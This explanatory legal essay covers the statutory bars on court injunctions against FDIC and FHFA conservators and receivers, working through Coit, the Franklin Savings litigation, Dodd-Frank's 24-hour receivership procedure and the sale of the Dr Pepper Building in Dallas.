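# Statutory bars on court injunctions against conservators and receivers

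## What the two statutes say about injunctions

Two statutes bar courts from interfering with a government agency that has taken control of a failing financial firm. Section 1821(j) of title 12 of the United States Code protects the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and takes charge of most banks that fail. Congress enacted it in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis. Section 4617(f) of the same title, enacted during the housing crash of 2008, protects the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The FHFA regulates the federal home loan banks, which lend to mortgage lenders, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders and resell them to investors. Under both sections, no court may "restrain or affect" the agency's work as a conservator or receiver. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court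 called section 4617(f) an "anti-injunction clause", a term that also describes section 1821(j).

### Conservators and receivers

A conservator takes control of a troubled firm to restore it and keep it running. A receiver takes control of a failed firm to liquidate it and pay its creditors. Either can be called a custodian. The bank statute, the U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds*, allows the FDIC as conservator to do what is necessary to put a bank "in a sound and solvent condition" and carry on its business. As receiver, the FDIC may place the bank in liquidation and turn its assets into money. The housing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, divides the roles the same way, except that it requires the FHFA as receiver to liquidate the firm, using the word "shall".

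In either role, the agency immediately acquires the firm's rights and the rights that stockholders, directors and officers hold with respect to the firm. It can run the business, collect debts owed to the firm and transfer assets without the owners' consent, and no other agency may direct how it uses those powers. The grounds for a takeover include insolvency, concealing books from examiners and willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, so a firm that can still pay its debts may also be taken over.

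Owners, lenders and business partners who stand to lose often ask a court for an injunction to stop the conservator or receiver before it sells or closes anything. They do so because damages after a sale are a poor substitute for the thing sold.

### The ordinary test for a preliminary injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. It is a form of equitable relief, which means a remedy other than ordinary money damages. Because a final judgment can take years, courts also issue provisional injunctions. A temporary restraining order lasts for days, and a preliminary injunction usually lasts until the court decides the case. A single federal district judge can issue either one.

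The standard test for the preliminary kind comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A plaintiff must establish four things:

- that he is likely to win the case;
- that without the order he is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later repair;
- that the balance of equities, or hardships, tips in his favor;
- that an injunction is in the public interest.

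*Winter* arose from Navy training off southern California, where ships practiced finding submarines with sonar. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the Navy had to prepare a full environmental impact statement on the harm to whales and dolphins. A district judge banned sonar from the remaining exercises. The court of appeals found the ban too broad, so the judge replaced it with six restrictions, two of which the Navy challenged. One of the two required crews to shut down the sonar whenever they spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The Navy's own limit was 200 yards, so the order made the shutdown zone's area more than 100 times larger. The President then declared the exercises essential to national security and exempted the Navy from one of the statutes at issue. The judge still refused to lift the restrictions, and the court of appeals affirmed.

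In November 2008 the Supreme Court vacated both. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the test requires a likelihood. They had also given too little weight to senior officers' judgment about what realistic training needs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a preliminary injunction is "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

The government therefore has an advantage when it can point to a public danger. But a judge must still weigh that danger against other interests, early in the case and often on a thin record, and the Court added that military interests do not always prevail. The Navy had the President's backing and still needed the Supreme Court to lift the restrictions on it. Where an anti-injunction clause applies, the judge does no such weighing, and a plaintiff who satisfies all four parts of the test still gets no injunction.

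### The clauses, phrase by phrase

Under section 1821(j), "no court may take any action" to "restrain or affect" the FDIC's use of its "powers or functions" when it acts "as a conservator or a receiver". Section 4617(f) uses the same language for the FHFA. Each clause exempts court action that the rest of its section authorizes or that the agency requests.

"No court" covers state and federal judges at every level. "Any action" covers more than injunctions, as the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held in *Telematics International, Inc. v. NEMLC Leasing Corporation* (1992). Telematics had pledged a certificate of deposit to guarantee another firm's performance of an equipment lease. The lessor's parent bank went into receivership in July 1991, and a month later the FDIC announced that the other firm was in default and that it would foreclose on the certificate.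 Telematics argued that its guarantee was invalid because only one party had signed the lease assignment on which it rested. It asked the court to enjoin the foreclosure or, failing that, to let it attach the certificate, which means seizing it through the court. The First Circuit refused both requests. An attachment that bound the FDIC would have had the same effect on the receiver as an injunction. The judges did not decide whether the guarantee was valid, because they thought Telematics could still pursue that question through the statute's claims procedure.

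"Affect" is broader than "restrain". An order to sell a building on different terms leaves the receiver free to sell, but it affects the sale. Read literally, "affect" would cover nearly every lawsuit, since even a judgment that the failed bank owed someone money changes what the receiver has to deal with. In *Coit*, described below, the Supreme Court had rejected that literal reading of the same two verbs in an older statute.

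The clause protects only the "powers or functions" that other provisions grant, which is why judges have held that it does not shield an agency exceeding its powers. The closing words, "as a conservator or a receiver", limit the protection to what the agency does in that role. Neither clause covers what the FDIC does as an insurer or what the FHFA does as a regulator.

Of the two exceptions, the one for review that the section itself provides matters more to outsiders. The firm may sue within 30 days of the appointment to have the custodian removed. Creditors of a firm in receivership have a separate path, with a timetable:

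- The receiver publishes a notice that gives creditors at least 90 days to file claims.
- It must decide each claim within 180 days of filing.
- A creditor whose claim it rejects, or fails to decide in time, then has 60 days to go to court.

Secured creditors who allege that the routine procedure would cause them irreparable injury can ask for a decision within 90 days. Under *Winter*, the same allegation could support a request for an order within days. The U.S. Code applies the 90-day timetable only to receivers, so it offers less recourse to someone injured by a conservator.

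The exception for agency requests benefits the agency, because the FDIC's board of directors or the FHFA's Director can ask a court to act when an order would help.

### The savings-institution law and *Coit*

Both clauses come from a 1966 law on savings and loan associations. Until then the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the federally chartered associations, had to hold a formal hearing before it could appoint a conservator or receiver. The 1966 law let the Board appoint one without notice on certain grounds, such as insolvency or concealed records, and gave the association 30 days afterward to sue for removal. The law added 12 U.S.C. 1464(d)(6)(C), under which no court could act "for or toward the removal of any conservator or receiver" except in the review that the subsection allowed. A court also could not "restrain or affect the exercise of powers or functions" of one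 unless the Board asked.

In 1985 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, read the second half of that sentence very broadly in *Hudspeth*. The receiver was the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured savings accounts much as the FDIC insured bank deposits. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted FSLIC to liquidate failed institutions quickly. If a court considered even the facial merits of a creditor's claim, it would delay the distribution of assets, and they counted that delay as a restraint. They concluded that only FSLIC could decide claims against the associations it was liquidating, subject to limited court review at the end. FSLIC later persuaded courts to dismiss contract, tort, antitrust and even racketeering suits.

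The Supreme Court ended this in *Coit Independence Joint Venture v. FSLIC* (1989). Coit, a real estate business, had taken loans of $20 million and $30 million from FirstSouth, a federal savings and loan association, to buy two parcels of undeveloped land.

Coit alleged that FirstSouth, as a condition of the loans, had demanded a share of any profit from selling the land, and that this share, added to the regular interest, made the loans usurious under Texas law. Coit sued in a Texas court in October 1986. Two months later the Board declared FirstSouth insolvent and appointed FSLIC as receiver, and a federal judge dismissed the suit under *Hudspeth*. Coit then filed a claim with FSLIC for about $113 million. After six months FSLIC answered that it had "retained" the claim "for further review", and Coit heard nothing more.

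On March 21, 1989, the justices held unanimously that Coit could have its claims decided in court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the clause protects only the powers FSLIC gets from other provisions, and that none of those provisions gave it the power to decide claims. Because the clause directly follows the 30-day removal suit, she also read it as barring late challenges to the appointment and "collateral attacks attempting to restrain the receiver from carrying out its basic functions". A court ruling on how much a failed firm owes does neither, since the receiver still holds the assets and controls who gets paid from them. Courts had drawn that distinction long before 1966.

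The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that lawsuits would slow the receiver down. A receiver can make interim distributions, so it need not delay payments to everyone while one creditor litigates. And if delay counted as restraint, the court review that *Hudspeth* allowed at the end of FSLIC's procedure would also be a restraint. A constitutional concern lay behind the statutory argument. Usury and breach of duty are the kind of private disputes that the Constitution normally reserves for independent judges, and FSLIC was often the largest creditor of the firms whose debts it wanted to rule on.

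Coit did not have to finish FSLIC's own procedure first, since that procedure set no time limit on claims held for review.

### The 1989 rewrite and the need for speed

Less than five months later, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA). The act set the deadlines that FSLIC's procedure had lacked. It also gave the FDIC section 1821(j), which kept the earlier statute's phrase "restrain or affect" but dropped its words about removal.

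Telematics based its argument on this history. The House report on the bill had described the new clause as binding courts "to the same extent" as the existing savings-institution law, and Telematics argued that the older law dealt only with attempts to remove the custodian. The First Circuit refused to read into section 1821(j) a limit that its text does not contain. The result would be the same even if the new clause reached no further than the old one, because *Coit* had read the old clause to protect a receiver's basic functions as well as its appointment, and collecting on a pledged deposit is plainly a basic function.

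Congress has particular reasons to want conservators and receivers in banking to act quickly. Depositors need their money, and the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to pay insured deposits "as soon as possible" after a bank closes. When the FHFA becomes receiver, firms that hold swaps and similar contracts with the failed company cannot terminate them because of the receivership until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The agency has until then to transfer the contracts to a sound buyer, so a restraining order of two or three days could use up the whole period. The First Circuit had a broader concern that, if injunctions were available, creditors could get a judge to examine every step a receiver proposed before the receiver could take it.

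In 2008 Congress copied the clause into section 4617(f) almost unchanged. Similar wording protects the government's custodians of failed credit unions, and the FDIC when it liquidates large financial companies under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

### The presumption of review and *Webster v. Doe*

These clauses run counter to American courts' settled presumption that Congress wants people to be able to challenge what federal agencies do. In June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court described that presumption as part of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency conduct. The Act makes exceptions where another statute precludes review and where the law commits a decision to the agency's discretion.

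The presumption can survive a strongly worded statute. In *Letting the "Sacred Cow" Run Loose*, a law review note on section 1821(j), Farmer (1996) describes *Traynor v. Turnage* (1988). The statute in that case made the Veterans' Administration's benefit decisions final on "any question of law or fact", but the Supreme Court still heard two veterans' claim that the agency had violated a law against disability discrimination. Farmer also points out how much weight the Court gives to other remedies. In *South Carolina v. Regan* (1984), it held that a statute against injunctions in tax matters did not bar a suit by a state that had no other way to bring its challenge.

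A separate presumption applies to injunctions. A court keeps its full equitable powers unless a statute limits them "in so many words, or by a necessary and inescapable inference". The Fifth Circuit applied this rule to the FDIC in *Sierra Club Lone Star Chapter v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1993). Because sections 1821(j) and 4617(f) do limit those powers in so many words, neither presumption can defeat them outright, but both can influence what counts as a custodian's power and what counts as affecting it. The Supreme Court enforced an explicit bar in June 2026, when it applied an immigration statute's bar on review to "alleged procedural errors" in *Mullin v. Doe*. The drug maker AstraZeneca, which was resisting a different bar in its own lawsuit, emphasized in *Plaintiffs' Combined Response to Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) that the justices had relied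 on the immigration statute's specific language.

Constitutional claims get stronger protection. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a covert electronics technician whom the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed in 1982 after he told a security officer that he was gay. The governing statute let the Director dismiss anyone "whenever he shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" for the country. The justices agreed that this gave courts no standard for judging whether a dismissal was advisable, so the technician could not challenge his on that ground. He could still argue that it violated the Constitution. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that if Congress means to bar constitutional claims, its intent "must be clear", in part because a law that prevented every court from hearing such a claim would itself raise a serious constitutional question.

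The government objected that lawsuits would mean "rummaging around" in the agency's secrets. Rehnquist answered that courts already heard employment discrimination suits against the agency and that judges could control disclosure. O'Connor and Scalia dissented on this point. O'Connor thought Congress could surely keep the lower federal courts out of a matter so close to the President's power over foreign relations. Scalia did not see how a decision could be both unreviewable and reviewable for constitutional defects, and he pointed out that the Constitution lets Congress give the lower courts less than the full judicial power.

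Neither anti-injunction clause mentions the Constitution. Under *Webster*, a court is therefore more likely to hear a claim that a conservator or receiver violated the Constitution than a claim that it broke a statute. In *Collins*, the justices barred the shareholders' statutory claim but heard their constitutional one. A court that hears a constitutional claim may still refuse an injunction, because *Webster* left the choice of remedy to the usual balancing of public and private interests.

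The same law would apply if a government seized an AI company to halt its work. Without a statute like these two, a single district judge who found the *Winter* test satisfied could stop the takeover within days, and the company could resume that work during the appeals.

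## Franklin Savings: challenging the takeover itself

Under the anti-injunction clauses, a seized firm's one direct way to remove its conservator or receiver is to sue within 30 days, arguing that the regulator had no lawful ground for the takeover. Franklin Savings Association of Ottawa, Kansas, brought such a suit in 1990 and won at trial but never regained control of its business, and its owners were still in court over the seizure 15 years later.

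### The seizure

Franklin had made home loans in eastern Kansas since 1889. In the 1980s its principal owner, the tax lawyer Ernest Fleischer, rebuilt it around mortgage-backed securities, which pay their holders from pools of home loans, and hedged against swings in interest rates. Its assets grew from $400 million to $11.4 billion, according to Kansas Public Radio's *Ernie Fleischer, Driving Force Behind Kansas-Based Franklin Savings, Dies at 89*. By the end of 1989 about 70 percent of its deposits came through brokers, who place savers' money where interest rates are high. Such deposits cost more than ordinary ones, and savers can withdraw them quickly.

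On February 15, 1990, M. Danny Wall, Director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), appointed the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) as conservator for Franklin without a hearing. FIRREA had created both agencies the year before, the OTS to oversee savings associations and the RTC to handle failed ones. Franklin was the largest savings and loan to have come under government control at that time. Wall stated in his order that the appointment was "not for the purpose of liquidation". He found that Franklin was in an unsafe and unsound condition, that losses would probably consume its capital, and that its practices were likely to drain its assets or harm depositors.

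Much of the disagreement was about accounting. Franklin reported $380 million of capital, the owners' cushion against losses. The Director wanted $472 million of write-offs, more than enough to wipe it out. Among other things, he thought Franklin had wrongly postponed reporting $119 million of losses on its hedges and should set aside $185 million against a possible default on its own bonds. Franklin answered that the risks behind the write-offs did not exist.

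### The trial

Franklin and its parent company, Franklin Savings Corporation, sued on March 12, 1990, five days before the deadline. OTS objected that Fleischer could not sue in the name of a firm he no longer controlled. Under that rule, only the conservator could have sued for the conservator's removal. Judge Saffels of the federal trial court in Kansas rejected the objection in *Franklin Savings Ass'n v. Director of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (1990), because Franklin's board had authorized Fleischer to sue if necessary.

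The judge expedited the case. In late March the parties agreed to an order that required OTS to give 24 hours' notice before it turned the conservatorship into a receivership. The trial began on June 25 and lasted 18 days. Twenty-five witnesses testified, and the parties introduced more than 650 exhibits.

On September 5, Saffels ruled for Franklin. He described the case as a dispute over accounting practices, with no hint of illegal or unethical conduct by the managers. He found that Franklin's treatment of its hedging losses followed generally accepted accounting principles, that Franklin could meet its capital requirements, and that OTS "lacked any factual basis" for the appointment. He did not think the regulators had acted in bad faith. They had probably reacted to the recent troubles of Silverado, a Colorado savings and loan, and had struggled with Franklin's unusual methods.

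Saffels ordered OTS to hand Franklin back at 10 o'clock the next morning and not to seize it again for 90 days without his permission. He acknowledged that six months under the RTC had changed the institution and that its managers might have trouble running it. But he blamed any such trouble on the wrongful seizure and did not consider it a reason to leave the conservator in place.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, stayed the order while it considered the appeal, so the RTC remained in charge.

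### A fresh look at the facts, or deference to the agency

On May 28, 1991, more than 15 months after the seizure, the Tenth Circuit reversed, mainly because of what Saffels had allowed into evidence. FIRREA required the court to dismiss the suit or order the conservator's removal "upon the merits", but it did not specify what material the court should examine or how much weight to give the Director's view.

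Earlier courts had read those three words in different ways. Some held a fresh trial and formed their own view of the facts. Others asked only whether the agency's file supported the decision. Saffels took a middle course, following a Chicago judge. He asked whether the appointment was arbitrary and capricious, the usual deferential test for agency action, but he let Franklin bring evidence that was not in the file.

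He had two main reasons. First, the government had taken the business without hearing from its owners, so he thought they were entitled to present their case at some point. Second, the file was incomplete. OTS had left out letters in which Franklin answered its criticisms in December 1989 and February 1990, and the file did not record what Franklin's managers had said at many meetings with the regulator.

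The appeals court thought the agency's file should ordinarily be enough to review the appointment. In *Franklin Savings Association v. Director, Office of Thrift Supervision* (Brorby, 1991), the court emphasized that Congress had let the Director act when a ground existed "in the opinion of the Director", because a savings association can lose its depositors' money quickly, and the insurance fund and then taxpayers bear the loss. The court read "upon the merits" to mean only that a court should decide whether a ground for the appointment existed, instead of disposing of the suit on a procedural point. If documents were missing, the court said, Saffels should have ordered OTS to produce them or called the Director to testify. The file also already set out the substance of Franklin's position.

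This choice nearly decides the outcome, as the two opinions show. Both judges said they were asking whether the appointment was arbitrary and capricious. Saffels heard Franklin's experts, found them more convincing than the government's and concluded that OTS had been wrong. Brorby asked whether a reasonable person with the Director's file could have reached the Director's conclusion, so he thought it hardly mattered whose experts were better. High-risk securities made up 40 percent of Franklin's assets. If the Director's experts thought that was too much and Franklin's thought it acceptable, that showed only that experts disagreed, and in Brorby's view a regulator does not act arbitrarily by siding with its own. He reasoned the same way about the accounting, since both sides' methods fell within accepted principles.

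A firm can seldom meet that test, because the regulator assembles the file before the firm knows that a seizure is coming. The main ground is also often a forecast, which judges are especially reluctant to second-guess. Brorby said that courts should not follow an agency blindly, and a seizure would still fail if the file supported none of the statutory grounds. But a regulator needs only one sound ground, and in Franklin's case the court accepted all three.

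Deference is easiest to defend on facts like Franklin's. Brorby pointed out that nobody disputed the underlying figures, such as how much of the deposit base came from brokers. The parties disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, a question Congress had given to the Director. The case for deference is weaker when a firm disputes the regulator's figures, because the firm may have had no chance to correct them before the administrative record closed.

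The deferential view has prevailed. The federal appeals courts in New Orleans and St. Louis had adopted it before *Franklin*, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania has applied it to credit union seizures.

Franklin also argued that Wall, who signed the order, held his office unconstitutionally. Saffels had ruled in June 1990 that he did, but upheld the conservator's appointment under the de facto officer doctrine, which protects the public acts of someone who appears to hold an office lawfully. The Tenth Circuit agreed with that use of the doctrine.

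### What happened to Franklin, and the later suits

During the litigation over its appointment, the conservator was selling Franklin's assets. The owners later alleged that it had dumped whole portfolios into saturated markets and had failed to use its power to cancel Franklin's high-interest bonds before publishing reports that showed reduced capital. Those reports led the bonds' trustee to take steps that caused Franklin large losses. The owners estimated the lost profits at about $500 million, but no court ever decided whether their allegations were true.

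After the takeover, the RTC, as conservator, also made the write-downs that OTS wanted. Clement, Schiffer and colleagues explained in their Supreme Court brief in *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States* that the conservator dated the adjustments to January 1990, the month before the seizure. Nobody disputed that a capital deficiency resulted, so Franklin's books came to show a shortfall from before the takeover.

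The parent company filed for bankruptcy in July 1991, and in 1992 the Supreme Court declined to hear Franklin's appeal. On July 16 of that year, OTS changed the RTC's role from conservator to receiver and ordered it to liquidate the association. Franklin and its parent sued again 29 days later, on August 14.

When the owners challenged the replacement of the conservator with a receiver, they did not even get a review of the file. FIRREA allowed a suit over an "appointment", but it separately let the Director "replace" a conservator with a receiver and provided no review of that step. In *Franklin Savings Ass'n v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (Crow 1993), a second Kansas judge dismissed the case on that reading. The owners relied on a 1990 ruling from Washington that had let Gibraltar Savings challenge a receiver that replaced a conservator. The judge distinguished that ruling because Gibraltar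 had never contested its conservatorship and the regulator there had made a new finding of insolvency.

The Tenth Circuit affirmed on September 16, 1994, in *Franklin Savings Association v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (Brorby, 1994). It also held that the parent could not sue, although it owned more than 90 percent of the stock, because the statute gave that right only to "the association".

The 1994 ruling is hard to reconcile with the 1991 ruling. In the earlier opinion, Brorby had justified deference partly on the ground that a conservator is a guardian who tries to restore the institution, so the appointment does not permanently take the owners' property. In 1994 the court treated that remark as irrelevant. It reasoned that the owners had lost control of the assets when the conservator arrived, so liquidation deprived them of nothing more, and that they might even receive whatever remained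 after creditors were paid. A regulator can therefore defend a conservatorship as the milder measure and then liquidate the firm without further review.

Brorby admitted he was concerned that the lack of review "could be used to conceal federal mismanagement". He was reassured that owners might be able to sue for compensation afterward, since a suit over completed acts does not restrain a receiver.

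The owners had already sued in 1993, seeking $820 million in damages for the RTC's conduct as conservator. They alleged that it had set out from the start to liquidate Franklin while claiming to preserve it. On May 4, 1999, the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit, in which the owners had never been able to demand documents or question witnesses. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for many wrongs but excludes "discretionary" decisions, even if officials abuse their discretion. Murphy (1999) read the RTC's manuals, which told staff to preserve value and time sales well, as setting general goals and leaving the choices to staff. The allegation of bad faith did not help the owners, because a court would have had to examine the officials' motives, which the exclusion exists to prevent.

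The owners refiled the tort claim in February 2000 under a provision of bankruptcy law. The Tenth Circuit (2004) upheld its dismissal. Clement, Keisler and colleagues recounted in *Franklin Savings v. United States* that the events dated from 1990 to 1992 and that the law gives claimants only two years to present a tort claim to the agency.

A separate claim, also from 1993, relied on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The specialized court for claims against the United States rejected it in 2003, an appeals court affirmed in May 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2005. The courts reasoned that anyone who buys a federally insured institution knows that regulators may seize it if it operates unsafely. Clement and Schiffer contrasted this with wartime seizures of a coal mine, a laundry and a railroad, whose owners had accepted no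 such condition and could claim payment. Deference in the first case also helped defeat the claim. Clement and Schiffer relied on the 1991 ruling to argue that, because the seizure was not arbitrary, the government had a right to occupy Franklin and its owners could not reopen the question.

Fleischer did win some cases. In 1995 a court awarded Franklin's owners $13 million in tax refunds, which went toward the litigation and toward paying in full the creditors of Franklin's parent, whose bankruptcy lasted 21 years. In 1996 a federal jury in Kansas City cleared him and two others of negligence in running Franklin. The government had sought $100 million in damages according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs*, or $125 million according to Kansas Public Radio. The verdict does not prove that the seizure was wrong, because negligence is a separate question from whether an institution is in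 an unsafe condition. Still, the government lost both times that someone weighed the evidence afresh, and it won where the court deferred to the regulator.

### The present rules

Three similar provisions now govern most of these challenges. Section 1821(c)(7) covers banks for which the FDIC has appointed itself conservator or receiver, section 1464(d)(2) covers savings associations, and section 4617(a)(5) covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the federal home loan banks. Each gives the seized firm the right to sue, but none mentions shareholders or creditors. Franklin's parent lost because of that omission.

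The firm has 30 days from the appointment to sue, either in the federal district court where it has its home office or in the one in Washington, D.C. The court must, "upon the merits", either dismiss the suit or order the custodian's removal. It cannot, for example, leave the conservator in place but forbid it to sell assets until the case is over. Nothing requires the court to rule by a particular date.

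Besides insolvency and the others already described, the long lists of grounds include an unsafe or unsound condition, losses likely to exhaust the firm's capital, too little capital to meet the regulator's standards, and a conviction for money laundering. The savings-association statute also still contains the phrase about the regulator's "opinion" that Brorby relied on. *United Western Bank v. Office of Comptroller* (Jackson, 2013) quotes another clause, under which the regulator determines "in the Director's discretion" that a ground exists, and that wording favors the regulator at least as strongly. OTS no longer exists, and other banking agencies now hold the power.

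The board's consent is also a sufficient ground for a takeover, which helps to explain why courts hear few of these cases. The statutes protect directors from liability to shareholders for consenting in good faith, whereas fighting the takeover means a lawsuit that the firm will probably lose.

The provisions differ on whether an institution can sue again when its conservatorship becomes a receivership, as Franklin's did in 1992. The savings-association statute still lets the regulator replace a conservator with a receiver and preserves review only of "the original appointment". Section 4617 has no replacement clause, and it allows a suit whenever the FHFA becomes "conservator or receiver". Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would therefore have a better argument for a second suit than Franklin did if the FHFA moved either company from conservatorship to liquidation.

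### The 24-hour procedure in the Dodd-Frank Act

In all these cases the government takes control first and defends itself in court later. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act reverses the order. It applies to large financial companies, such as bank holding companies and brokerages, whose collapse could endanger the wider financial system. Ordinary bankruptcy would normally deal with them. Under Title II the FDIC can become receiver instead, and it must liquidate the company. Section 5382 of title 12 sets out the steps:

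1. The Secretary of the Treasury decides that the company meets the act's criteria and notifies it. If its board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC and no court is involved.
2. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a petition under seal in the federal district court in Washington.
3. The judge notifies the company and holds a confidential hearing at which it may oppose the petition. The judge may ask only whether two of the Secretary's findings are arbitrary and capricious: that the firm is a "financial company" as the act defines one, and that it is in default or in danger of default.
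4. The judge has 24 hours from receiving the petition. If the judge has not ruled by then, the petition succeeds automatically and the liquidation begins.
5. A judge who rejects the petition must give written reasons at once and let the Secretary amend it and file again immediately.
6. The losing side may appeal within 30 days, on the same narrow question, but no court may stay the decision in the meantime.

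Anyone who recklessly discloses the Secretary's decision, the petition or the court proceedings faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

Franklin waited almost seven months for a first ruling, and by then the institution had changed. Title II gives a company a hearing while it is still intact, but the court has only one day to decide a question that took Saffels an 18-day trial. If the court does not rule in that time, the Secretary's petition is granted automatically, so a judge who needs longer can preserve the company only by ruling against the Secretary.

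### The due process objections and *Big Spring*

Critics brought the constitutional objections to court in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*. A small Texas bank and two advocacy groups filed the suit in June 2012, mainly over parts of the Dodd-Frank Act other than Title II. Eleven states later joined to challenge Title II, arguing that it violated due process, the separation of powers and the constitutional requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws.

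The first due process objection is that a company has only hours to answer a petition that the government may have spent weeks preparing. Its creditors get no hearing before the takeover, and because of the secrecy they may not know it is coming. Another objection is that the judge may not review two of the findings the Secretary must also make before acting: that the company's failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. Under the default rule, a company can even pass into liquidation without any judge having decided that the law allows it.

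The defense rests partly on *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to seize a savings association first and hold a hearing afterward. Saffels relied on that case when he rejected the argument that Franklin's owners should have had a hearing before the seizure. Title II provides more than *Fahey* required, because it includes a hearing in advance. Secrecy and speed also have a practical purpose, since lenders who learned that a petition was pending would pull out their money, and the company could fail before the judge ruled. Creditors can file claims later, and the act promises them at least what they would have received in a bankruptcy liquidation.

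The precedent fits Title II imperfectly. In *Fahey*, the Supreme Court approved a seizure with a hearing to follow. Under Title II, the company can present its case only at the hearing within the 24 hours, and any appeal after that is limited to a narrow question. Courts have also stressed that banks accept the risk of seizure in return for deposit insurance. Some companies covered by Title II have no insured deposits, so they made no such bargain.

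The courts did not resolve any of this. A district judge in Washington dismissed the suit in August 2013, and in July 2015 the federal appeals court there upheld the dismissal of the states' claims. The states had argued that Title II reduced the value of their pension funds' investments because it lets the FDIC pay some creditors more than others of the same rank. The judges held that the states lacked standing (a concrete enough injury to sue) because any loss depended on a future liquidation that might never happen. The bank's separate challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went ahead.

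No Treasury Secretary is known to have used Title II. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC became receiver under the ordinary bank statutes, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent company filed for bankruptcy.

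## The Dr Pepper Building: a receiver accused of breaking another law

Franklin's owners challenged the takeover itself. Other plaintiffs accept the takeover but object to something the conservator or receiver does afterward, sometimes because it violates a statute unrelated to banking. In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1993), preservation groups wanted the FDIC to follow a preservation statute before it sold a Dallas landmark to a developer who planned to demolish it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them, although demolition is irreversible and they had no other evident way to enforce the statute.

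### The building and the buyer

The Dr Pepper Building, on East Mockingbird Lane, dated from 1948 and was the soft-drink company's headquarters until 1986. It was a late example of Art Moderne, a style of smooth walls, flat roofs and glass block. According to the City of Dallas' *Dr. Pepper Headquarters*, the style drew on the industrial design of the 1930s and 1940s. The building had been collateral for a loan from First Republic Bank, and the FDIC acquired it after the bank failed.

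In March 1993 the FDIC negotiated a sale to DalMac Investment Corporation, which wanted the land for a strip shopping center. The city's Landmark Commission called a public hearing on whether to make the building a landmark. Hours before the hearing, DalMac applied for a demolition permit, according to *The Banking Crisis and Cultural Resources* (Bloom, 1994), a master's thesis that draws on the court filings. An FDIC lawyer signed the application, according to *HPL Joins Lawsuit Against FDIC Over Dr Pepper Building* (1993), in Historic Preservation League News, the newsletter of one of the groups that sued.

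Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act of 1966 requires a federal agency to "take into account" how a planned project would affect any property that is in the National Register of Historic Places or eligible for it. The agency must also give the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a separate federal body, a reasonable opportunity to comment. In practice, the agency works out with the state's preservation officer whether the project would do harm and, if so, signs an agreement on how to reduce it. The Council then has up to 30 days to review the agreement. When the project is a sale, the agency usually adds a covenant to the deed that requires the buyer to protect the building. But the act requires only consultation, so an agency that has consulted and responded to the comments may still sell to a buyer who plans to demolish the building.

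The Dr Pepper Building was eligible for the register. The FDIC never claimed to have carried out the review, arguing instead that the act did not apply. Its acting chairman wrote to a Texas congressman that the FDIC was not serving as a federal agency when it liquidated a failed bank's assets, because it was only exercising the bank's rights.

That argument affected many properties. The RTC, which took the same position, owned about 28,000 properties in October 1992, and its asset managers flagged 7,903 of them as possibly historic or archaeological. Bloom reports that reviewers had examined 13,228 properties by the end of 1993 and found 783 of them culturally significant, while the FDIC kept no list of such properties.

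### From restraining order to dismissal

The nonprofit National Trust for Historic Preservation and two Texas groups sued on May 3, 1993. They had to act before the sale because, as everyone agreed, a private buyer would have no obligations under the federal act.

Four days later a federal judge in Washington issued a temporary restraining order that barred the FDIC from selling or demolishing the building before a hearing on May 14 unless it complied with the act. The groups had met every part of the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction. The judge found "absolute irreparable harm", thought the groups might well win, thought a short delay would not seriously harm the FDIC, and considered the order in the public interest.

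On May 14 a different judge agreed that their case was strong but refused the injunction and dismissed the suit because section 1821(j) deprived the court of jurisdiction. The appeals court paused the sale while it considered the case. On May 28, without hearing oral argument, it ruled two to one for the FDIC, which completed the sale by the end of the month. By July, DalMac had resold two-thirds of the 15-acre site to the grocery chain Kroger, according to Historic Preservation League News' *Dr Pepper Building Still Endangered* (1993).

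### Why irreversible harm made no difference

The majority, Judges Ruth Bader Ginsburg and A. Raymond Randolph, started from the wording of the clause. Selling a failed bank's assets is a routine function of a receiver, and an order against the sale would clearly restrain that function. The groups answered that the clause exists only to stop creditors from going around FIRREA's claims procedure, and so does not apply to people who could never use that procedure. The judges replied that a different subsection already makes the claims procedure exclusive, so on that reading section 1821(j) would add little. They added that Congress knows how to make such a bar depend on another remedy, since the statute that keeps federal courts from enjoining state taxes applies only where the state offers a "plain, speedy and efficient remedy".

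The groups also argued that the FDIC was not acting as a receiver. It had acquired the building under section 1823, as an insurer, and section 1821(j) by itself does not cover what the FDIC does in that role. But section 1823 gives the FDIC, for any asset it acquires that way, all the "rights, powers, privileges, and authorities" of a receiver, and the judges counted immunity from injunctions among them.

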